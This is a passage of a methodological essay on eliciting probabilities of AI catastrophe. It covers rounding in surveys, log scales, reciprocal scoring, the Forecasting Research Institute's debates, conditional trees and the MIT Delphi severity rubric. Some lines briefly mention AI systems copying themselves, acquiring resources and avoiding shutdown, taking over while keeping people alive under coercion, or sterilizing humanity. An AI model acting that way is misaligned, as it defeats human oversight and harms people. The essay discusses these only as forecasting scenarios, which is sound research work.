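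Averaging doesn't correct the error introduced when experts round to whole percentages. If 100 experts all believe the probability is 1 in 5,000 (0.02%), but 70 write 0% and 30 write 1%, the median is 0% and the mean is 0.3%, 15 times too high. The mean would be right only if exactly two of them wrote 1% and the rest wrote 0%.

Zeros are a problem even in surveys that allow decimals. Analysts often prefer the geometric mean for probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude. This is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers, so a single zero makes the result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament, therefore left zeros out of its averages. But this removes the most skeptical participants, including those who would have written one in a billion if pressed.

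Morris also points out a psychological problem that a finer scale can't fix. People usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but they overweight it when asked to think about it. A long questionnaire about a very unlikely disaster may therefore raise respondents' estimates.

### "Fifty-fifty" and the Harvard survey

Some people write 50% when they mean that they don't know, as in the phrase "fifty-fifty". But a 50% probability of human extinction is a bold claim. If 90 experts write 0.02% because they believe it, and another ten write 50% because they have no idea, the mean is about 5% while the median is still 0.02%. This is a good reason to report the median alongside the mean.

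A survey can reduce the problem by offering "don't know" as an answer or by asking about confidence separately, as Kestin and Soares (2026) did in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026 they surveyed the audience at Harvard University before and after a talk by Soares about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a discussion with Kestin. They used AI Impacts' general extinction question but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges instead of a blank box for a number. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both times.

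| Range offered | Label | Value used in the calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | more likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | near certain | 97.5% |

The median answer rose from "roughly a coin flip" (50%) before the talk to "more likely than not" (70%) afterwards, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the respondents chose the same range both times. Only 17% had been very or completely confident in their first answer, so some of those who chose "roughly a coin flip" may have meant "don't know". Checking this would require looking separately at how confident that group was.

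The ranges are useless for small probabilities. The lowest range includes the tournament experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and both of the public's medians for AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, so a survey with these ranges would have missed the entire effect of the institute's change of format. It would also record a belief of 1 in 5,000 as 2.5%, 125 times too high. The labels may push answers up further, because the word "possible" first appears at 20%, and someone who considers extinction unlikely but certainly possible might avoid a box labeled "impossible".

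Kestin and Soares chose ranges because a general audience finds them easy to use, but acknowledge that ranges don't capture small changes. They also list the ranges among several possible reasons why their audience's estimates were so much higher than those of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey. The main reason is surely that the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk with that title.

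### Odds and logarithmic scales

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that expected frequencies may work better than percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. An expert can write "1 in 5,000" without counting zeros. The paper also warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form when X differs. The form is awkward because a larger X means a smaller risk.

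A logarithmic scale gives small probabilities as much room as large ones. *The Improbability Scale* proposes the formula −log₁₀(*p*), where *p* is the probability. An event that is certain scores 0, and each additional point means the event is ten times less likely.

| Event | Probability | Improbability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin landing tails | 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
| Extinction from AI, experts | 3% | 1.5 |
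| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.4 |
| The expert's belief in the example above | 1 in 5,000 | 3.7 |
| Extinction from any cause, public, "1 in X" form | 1 in 15 million | 7.2 |
| Jackpot in the Powerball lottery | about 1 in 292 million | 8.5 |

Rounding to the nearest tenth on this scale changes a probability by at most about 12%, however small it is. But the scale squeezes high probabilities together, with 90% at 0.05 and 99% at 0.004. This would be inconvenient in a survey of AI safety researchers, some of whom give probabilities this high. The logarithm of the odds, log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)), spreads out high and low probabilities equally. It puts 50% at 0, 99% at about 2 and 1 in 5,000 at about −3.7. Neither scale has a finite value for a probability of zero, so a survey would need a separate box for "impossible", which would usefully distinguish people who mean zero from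 people who are rounding.

Such scales are unfamiliar, and even specialists can find simpler formats difficult. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that experts on oesophageal cancer felt uncomfortable marking probabilities on a line labeled only at 0, 0.5 and 1, and seemed to space their marks to look nice. They also struggled to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. It is hardly easier to picture 5,000 Earths with AI killing everyone on one of them.

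A logarithmic scale can also anchor answers. If it runs from 0 to 10, its midpoint is 1 in 100,000, and respondents with no firm opinion may end up near there instead of at 50%. A commenter on Morris's post suggested first asking respondents whether the probability lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then having them narrow it down. This requires no logarithms, but the survey designers still have to choose the highest and lowest ranges.

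### Rewarding predictions of other people's predictions

Forecasters need a reason to think hard about their answers, and better formats don't provide one. Forecasting tournaments normally do this by paying for accuracy once the outcome is known, but a forecast about 2100 takes too long to check, and nobody could be paid if humanity died out. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) regard ordinary tournaments as a poor fit for the subject, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

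One proposed solution is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed for questions that nobody can check in time. The organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

Their example has three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win only if all three answers match. They could therefore win by all writing 0. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modeling, and that anyone who does it will get the same answer. Then they can win only by doing the modeling too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea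 as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. The truth is the natural choice if everyone expects the others to aim for it.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against the outcome, or to a control group with neither. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group.

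The objection is that the method rewards conformity. A forecaster who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 3%, but expects the other team's median to be 0.4%, does best by writing 0.4%. Karger, Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that people may shade their answers to match biases they expect in others, ignore information that only they have, or put in little effort. They reply that forecasters with strong records have less reason to suspect each other of bias, and that large teams make private information rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They suggest having judges grade the written arguments to discourage low effort.

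These replies work well for questions on which careful people tend to agree, and the example with Anna depends on that agreement. But the tournament's participants still disagreed about extinction from AI after months of work. Two teams of experts would probably settle near 3% and two teams of superforecasters near 0.4%, and each forecaster would earn a good prize for predicting the answers of people like themselves. Reciprocal scoring would also preserve the errors that come from the answer format. For example, if everyone expects the others to round up to 1%, they will score best by answering 1% too.

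In the tournament, the institute rewarded participants for accurately predicting others' forecasts, because this might be an early sign of who is reliable. The participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have been better judges in general. But people often assume that others think as they do, so participants whose own views were close to the group's median could have predicted it well without any special insight into the risk.

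## Death counts and life ratings as thresholds for catastrophe

After its 2022 tournament ended in a stalemate, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Most of the questions about disaster were about how many people AI might kill, but a few were about a disaster that people survive, measured by how they would rate their own lives.

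### Two camps and a million-year collapse

Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All of them had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group was a mix of AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the institute found partly through staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the two groups debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

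The main forecast was the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the project's full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines this as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years, with a population below one million or a world economy that produces less than $1 trillion a year.

| Median probability by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
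|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years | 1% | 32% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of political and public attention to AI since the release of GPT-4, not because of the skeptics' arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later described the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis*.

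The definition leaves out futures in which AI takes over but keeps people alive. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such futures, including one in which AI preserves humans to trade with distant aliens. The participant had moved some probability to an outcome the question didn't cover, and had not become more confident that humans would stay in control. A reader of the report thought the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover, because he expected the economy to boom and some humans to survive, possibly under AI systems that forced them to do things against their will.

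The researchers wanted a broader definition, closer to Ord's, but they couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. Deaths and economic output are much easier to measure.

### A life rating below 4

One participant suggested a further survey on a wider range of outcomes. Participants gave a probability for each outcome by 2100, assuming that nothing other than AI wiped out humanity first. In the rows with life ratings, the probabilities are also conditional on people deploying powerful AI and the population staying above half its 2023 level. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

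| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI leads to the loss of over half the population, but not extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Life rating below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 4% | 2% |
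| Life rating below 4, mainly because of AI without such intent | 2.5% | 1% |
| Life rating from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Life rating above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI exists, but hardly anyone deploys it | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI does not exist | 10% | 12% |

The skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about life ratings. Their medians for the six bad outcomes add up to 7.56%, of which 6.5 points come from low life ratings. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, of which 15.5 points come from extinction and only 3 from low life ratings. These shares are rough, because medians for separate outcomes don't have to add up to the median for their total, but the contrast is large.

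Over the next thousand years, the median skeptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of the six bad outcomes would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as greater agreement. But if the pattern before 2100 continues, the skeptics' 30% mostly reflects futures with unhappy survivors, while the concerned group's 40% mostly reflects extinction. The project did not ask participants to break down their forecasts by outcome for the later centuries, so the two groups may still disagree about what the disaster would be.

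The life rating follows the method of the World Happiness Report, an annual ranking of countries. Pollsters ask people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible life for them, and to say which step they are on. The survey used the average rating in the median country, which was Bolivia in 2020–2022, with 5.684. The threshold of 4 is about 1.7 points below that. Several countries already average less than 4, so a future could fall below the threshold without being hellish.

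A rating of 0 on this ladder means the worst possible life respondents imagine for themselves, so the amount of suffering it represents varies. A farmer may imagine losing his land and going hungry, while a former prisoner may imagine being tortured for years. If AI kept people in pain worse than anyone has ever felt, they still couldn't give a rating below 0. Other people who learned that such torment existed might imagine a worse possible life for themselves than before, and then rate their own poverty at 4 instead of 2. In principle, average ratings could therefore rise because the worst lives had become worse.

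Using the median is also a problem because every country counts once, regardless of its population. If 40 out of 100 countries fall to 0 and the other 60 stay at 6, the median is still 6, even if most of humanity lives in the 40. Honest ratings would probably be hard to collect in a global surveillance state, which is the survey's example of how people could use AI to do great harm, because frightened people might well rate their lives higher than they really think they are.

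Life ratings leave out animals and AI systems, which don't answer polls. If humans rated their lives at 9 while trillions of artificial minds suffered, this would count as "life rating above 8", the best outcome in the survey. The median concerned participant gave that outcome 38%. The five-outcome question in the AI Impacts surveys has the same gap.

Even so, the life rating let participants report a future in which people survive but are miserable, which the tournament's definitions did not. Without it, the skeptics' 6.5 points would have seemed to be part of the probability of a future without catastrophe.

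### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public in regular waves since June 2025. The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The causes forecasters mentioned most were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military AI.

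Respondents also estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
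| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts expect serious accidents but consider a global catastrophe unlikely, even if AI progresses rapidly. Readers might think the experts expect a disaster if they saw only the 62%, or that they are relaxed if they saw only the 1%. Asking the same respondents about a series of increasingly severe thresholds shows both their concern about accidents and their doubt that a global catastrophe will happen.

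These thresholds leave a very large gap in the middle. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the 50 deaths in the lower threshold, so the results don't show whether experts expect events that kill thousands or tens of millions. The lower threshold also combines deaths with economic damage. A cyberattack could do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone, so it's unclear how much of the 62% probability is for deaths.

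Thresholds that are close together can show what people disagree about. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe was about five eighths of its median for the death of more than 60% of humanity, compared with about one eighth for the skeptics. The skeptics doubted both that AI would kill most people and that the survivors would fail to recover. The comparison is approximate because the 60% threshold counts only deaths within five years, while extinction could take longer. One skeptic, called "Blake" in the report, wondered why an immortal AI would rush when it could sterilize humanity slowly.

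A ladder also gives a minimum for expected deaths. In this made-up example, two experts agree on the first threshold.

| Share of humanity that AI kills | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 5% | 5% |
| At least 50% | 1% | 4% |
| Everyone | 0.1% | 3% |

If the survey has only the first threshold, one can conclude only that C and D each expect at least 5% × 10% = 0.5% of humanity to die. With all three, one can multiply each probability by the share of humanity that its threshold adds to the previous one, then sum the results. The minimum is then 5% × 10% + 1% × 40% + 0.1% × 50% = 0.95% for C and 5% × 10% + 4% × 40% + 3% × 50% = 3.6% for D. In a population of eight billion, these are 76 million and 288 million expected deaths.

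Adding more death thresholds to this scale would not make it capture suffering risks. The scale ends at human extinction, so thresholds at 99% and 99.9% would only distinguish between outcomes in which nearly everyone dies. Torment that everyone survives would still count as zero deaths, and suffering minds that AI created after human extinction would not change the count.

Other measures can capture harms that death counts miss. In the same wave, the panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five. This count can reflect a loss of freedom even if nobody dies. It doesn't measure how cruel the governments are or whether anyone could ever remove them, and it can't go above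 ten.

### What other panelists will say

Combining the forecasts for slow and rapid progress into a single probability would require knowing how likely each scenario is. The panel had considered similar scenarios in 2025, but the resulting figures are not probabilities. The average expert's figures were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, with a moderate scenario in between.

The institute had asked the panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest to reality at the end of 2030. It first reported the results as if experts had given rapid progress a 23% chance. Readers objected that the closest of three scenarios may still not have come true. They also pointed out that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability.

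Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be hard to classify and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and a 75% chance that nobody will. If each reports the share they expect on average, both answer 25%, even though the first sees no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid and the second sees a 25% chance. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

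The panel is useful because someone has to decide in 2030 which scenario came closest, and no official statistic will settle it. Forecasters predict the verdict that the panel will give after seeing what happened, whereas in reciprocal scoring they predict each other's current forecasts. A panel could also judge whether a dystopia had come about, which was the problem that led the earlier project to count deaths and economic output. To get a real probability, the survey would only have to ask how likely it is that more than half of the panel will choose a given answer.

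The method has two weaknesses when applied to suffering risks. If experts in 2050 still can't tell whether AI systems suffer, a low predicted vote could mean either that forecasters expect little suffering or that they expect the panel to overlook it. In the worst futures, there may also be no panel to vote.

### Conditional trees

Forecasters make a remote outcome easier to discuss by connecting it to events people can observe sooner. In a conditional tree, they estimate how likely such an event is, and how likely the remote outcome would be if the event happened and if it didn't. They can then add further events to each branch.

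For example, "Yael", one of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, thought it 31.5% likely that METR or a similar organization that tests AI for dangerous capabilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If this happened, Yael's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be 30.5%, and if it didn't, 19.4%. The overall probability is the weighted average, 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, or about 22.9%.

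This arithmetic also exposes contradictions. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance, and says that catastrophe would then be 50% likely, can't put the overall probability of catastrophe at 1%, because this branch alone contributes 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants revise such answers. They then dropped the 13 of 647 sets of forecasts that were still inconsistent or that implied a catastrophe was impossible or certain if the event didn't happen.

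In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the method to look for early signs of extinction from AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probabilities. The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which depends on how much an event would change a forecast and how likely the event is.

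A question about a dramatic event can therefore rank low. In the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic would raise the probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the median skeptic gave such events only a 0.2% chance, and so expected to learn little from the question.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. One of the best was about people losing power to AI systems without necessarily dying. The answer would be yes, for example, if AI systems kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens in some country from taking part in a national election by 2030. These rankings come from only eight people and depend on how they expect to change their minds,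 which may differ from how they will.

The same approach could make a suffering risk easier to estimate. This tree follows a single path, with made-up probabilities.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| AI systems that can suffer exist by 2100 | 40% |
| They come to outnumber humans by a million to one | 10% |
| Most of them suffer more than they enjoy their lives | 5% |

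Multiplying the three answers gives 0.2%, which rounds to 0 in a survey that uses whole percentages, although each answer is large enough to enter. Researchers can also look for the first step long before the outcome itself.

But errors in the three estimates multiply, so if each is half what it should be, the result is an eighth of what it should be. The path also leaves out every other way vast suffering could come about, such as a permanent dictatorship over humans, so the total is too low unless the survey adds branches for these.

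One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration got very different estimates from two methods. This participant first estimated the chance of existential catastrophe directly, at 0.2%. Working through a series of questions from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which divide the risk into steps, then produced about a hundredth of that. The participant admitted to having rounded up earlier, partly out of a dislike of forecasting 0%, but did not adopt the lower figure and settled on 0.1%.

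## The five-level severity scale in the 2025 MIT Delphi study

Death counts and life ratings each measure one kind of harm, but in 2025 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland put ten kinds on a single scale so that experts could compare risks as different as biased hiring software and AI-designed weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

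The team ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see the group's answers and may revise their own. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Panelists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Some nominated themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people the team emailed or other participants suggested, 163 (20%) took part.

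The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. This keeps specialists in privacy law from guessing about bioweapons, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about risks in their own field.

### A hundred points and five levels

The 24 risks come from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists into categories such as "fraud & scams" and "AI misalignment". For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts.

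A rubric defined each level in ten areas of harm. This table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | minor injuries at most | under $10,000 | minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
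| 4 Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in |

The other areas are toxic content, discrimination, civil rights, privacy, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. Harm in any one of the ten areas can make a risk count as catastrophic. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online chart of the results, the study asked experts how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" the risk between 2025 and 2030, so an expert could add up the damage from thousands of small incidents, even if none was a disaster on its own.

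In most severity surveys, respondents pick one level. Saeri and colleagues rejected this format because it hides how uncertain respondents are. In this made-up example, both experts would choose "substantial" if they had to pick one level.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert E | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Expert F | 25 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 3.0 |

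E is fairly sure that the harm will be moderate. F has little idea what will happen and gives catastrophe a 25% chance. The points show this difference, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for the worst.

The mean level also hides the difference between E and F, because it treats the steps between levels as equal, while the financial range of each level starts at least 100 times higher than that of the level below. If the harm is purely financial, E's expected loss is at most about $1.1 billion, because E gives only 10 points to the "severe" level, whose range ends at $10 billion. F's expected loss is at least $25 billion (25% of $100 billion). The two have the same mean level, although F's expected loss is more than 20 times E's.

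### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks, on average, at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. These five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
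| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems that are good at things like deception, hacking or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

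The mean severities lie within 0.05 of each other, so they are almost useless for ranking these risks. The probabilities of catastrophe differ much more. Catastrophe is about 1.7 times as probable for dangerous capabilities as for false information, though their mean severities differ by less than 2%. False information must have more points on the middle levels, which offset its lower chance of catastrophe. Moving ten points from "negligible" to "minor" raises the mean as much as moving ten points from "severe" to "catastrophic", although neither of the two lowest levels includes any deaths.

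The probabilities are a better guide, but still a rough one. Their confidence intervals overlap, and they cover only the uncertainty about the panel's average, not the possibility that the whole panel is wrong. A different set of people also rated each risk. Only 34 rated environmental harm, so one person who moved all 100 points onto "catastrophic" could raise the average for that level by almost three percentage points. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold, and say that small changes to the rubric could move some risks across it.

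The survey didn't ask for the combined probability of catastrophic harm, and eighteen risks at 10% don't make disaster almost certain. If each had exactly a 10% chance of causing such harm and they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the risks overlap heavily. An AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and might be released because of competitive dynamics. If every catastrophe the experts had in mind also counted under "dangerous capabilities", the total would be only 21.5%. The averages are compatible with any total between these two figures, and with some outside them.

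With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of each risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, several times the gap between the risks ranked first and fifth. The probability of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics. For five risks, it stayed above 10%. The description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so experts may have pictured anything from a few voluntary audits to a strict licensing law.

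### Two million deaths or eight billion

The way an expert spreads the points shows how likely they think a catastrophe is, but not how large a catastrophe they have in mind. Two experts could each put 20 points on "catastrophic" and both be thinking of deaths, but have different numbers of deaths in mind.

| | Points on "catastrophic" | What the expert pictures | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
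| Expert G | 20 | a pandemic that kills 2 million people | 20% × 2 million = 400,000 |
| Expert H | 20 | the loss of all 8 billion lives | 20% × 8 billion = 1.6 billion |

H expects 4,000 times as many deaths as G, but their scores are identical if they distribute their other 80 points the same way. More rounds wouldn't reveal the difference unless they mentioned it in their written comments. Participants in a Delphi study can therefore appear to converge while picturing very different events.

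The scale is much finer at the low end than at the high end. It has separate levels for a severe injury, a few dozen casualties and several hundred, but it puts a disaster that kills 2 million people at the same level as an existential threat to humanity. This makes it poorly suited to extreme risks, though it works well for everyday harms such as discrimination and privacy breaches, where differences between the low levels matter.

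One participant, commenting on the loss of a shared sense of reality, asked for a level above "catastrophic". They argued that trade wars and armed conflicts already cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and that the scale "can go a lot higher". A sixth level would help with such cases, but it would have the same problem as the fifth if it had no upper limit.

Unlike a death count, the rubric covers an AI-powered dictatorship that keeps the whole world in misery without killing anyone. An expert who fears this outcome can report it as catastrophic in the civil rights column, whose top level includes the complete abolition of rights. But the survey wouldn't distinguish this fear from G's pandemic, and none of the ten columns measures how much people suffer. The rubric also omits psychological harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates reported incidents on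 a similar five-level scale, has added it as a category, along with harm to people's knowledge and child sexual exploitation.

### How many dollars equal a death

Saeri and colleagues concede that a level may not represent the same severity in every column. They suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths rather than more than one million. The lower levels have similar problems. Election interference is rated "minor", the same as an injury from which the victim recovers, but many people would consider a stolen national election far worse.

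Deaths and financial losses are easier to compare because both thresholds are numerical. If every casualty is a death, "substantial" begins at one death or $1 million, and "severe" at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. But "catastrophic" begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 per death. At $1 million per death, the financial threshold for "catastrophic" would be $1 trillion, ten times higher.

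Some experts seem to have judged severity by financial loss. Written comments on false information, cyberattacks and fraud all give the catastrophic threshold as $20 billion a year, presumably $100 billion divided by five years, and say that losses already exceed it. The comments are anonymous and could all be from the same person. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were unemployed for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even though society as a whole might be flourishing. Their lost pay would total exactly $100 billion, which meets the threshold without any deaths.

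The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities may therefore reflect mostly deaths, mostly financial losses or a mixture, since the experts didn't report which column they had used. It is not the probability that AI kills a million people. It is also much higher than the forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They attribute the gap to the difference between 1 million and 800 million deaths, but part of it must be because financial losses alone can make an outcome "catastrophic", and a panel of AI risk specialists may also be more worried than the forecasters.

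The trade publication IDM began its report on the study by warning of a "very real risk" that AI could cause an international catastrophe within five years. It gave the financial threshold in the next sentence, but few readers will take "catastrophe" to include losses from five years of online fraud.

The financial and property damage columns also have a gap. "Severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level, as one participant noticed while filling in the survey. "Catastrophic" originally started at $10 billion, but the team raised this to $100 billion after pilot tests in which six experts talked through their answers aloud. Their comments led the team to conclude that $10 billion was too low, partly because estimates of the current annual damage from some of the risks already exceeded it. The team did not raise the upper limit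 of "severe" to match.

Saeri and colleagues decided against adding a level to fill the gap because they thought it would make the survey more tiring without adding much precision. But they could have filled the gap without a new level by extending "severe" to $100 billion. The change to the threshold also shows how much the results depend on the rubric. Before the pilot, an expert who was certain that fraud would cost $50 billion would have put all 100 points on "catastrophic". Afterwards, an expert with the same forecast had to choose between two levels, neither of which included $50 billion.

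### Are five levels enough for five years?

Saeri and colleagues wanted levels concrete enough for experts to use consistently and few enough not to overwhelm them. They reasoned that a three-year period might have tied the answers too closely to what AI can do now, while ten or fifteen years would have added uncertainty without making the findings much more useful to decision-makers.

These choices suit each other, because someone setting priorities for the next five years mainly needs to know which risks could get very bad in that time. A government that would act to prevent a million deaths doesn't first need to know whether the true figure is ten million. Extinction by 2030 is also improbable enough that most of the points the experts put on "catastrophic" are presumably for disasters short of extinction, so they probably resemble G more than H.

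The defense works for deciding whether to act at all. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, made the same point when it announced the study. But the two frameworks they cite are for dam safety and mainly concern the lives that would be lost if a dam failed, so they are a poor standard for a category that a country could reach through fraud losses.

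Five levels work less well for choosing between risks, which was the purpose of the study. Because 18 of the 24 risks exceed 10%, a government that can't tackle all of them at once needs to know which catastrophes would be worst. Small probabilities of extinction could change the answer completely. Suppose an expert gives 20 points to "catastrophic", 19 for a disaster that kills 2 million people and one for extinction. The 19 points contribute 380,000 expected deaths, and the single point contributes 80 million. That point accounts for more than 99% of the expected deaths, but the survey can't distinguish it from the other 19.

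A sixth severity level would have added little work for the experts. For each risk, an expert already had to enter 38 numbers: ten for severity (five levels in two scenarios), fourteen for the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of organizations and people, and fourteen for the vulnerability of economic sectors. A sixth level would have raised the total to 40. It would also have needed a new description for each of the ten areas of harm, and these would have been hard to write. For example, it is hard to think of a privacy breach worse than the global loss of privacy. An easier option would have been to ask only the experts who put points on "catastrophic" how many of those points were for extinction or something worse.

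The short period is a more serious limitation for suffering risks. Authoritarian lock-in counts as catastrophic, but it's unclear whether experts should include the suffering it causes after the deadline. Michael and colleagues' statement about nuclear war has the same ambiguity. A longer period wouldn't fully solve this, because experts know less about the distant future. A conditional tree that starts with something irreversible happening by 2030 would be more practical.

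### The rating for AI welfare

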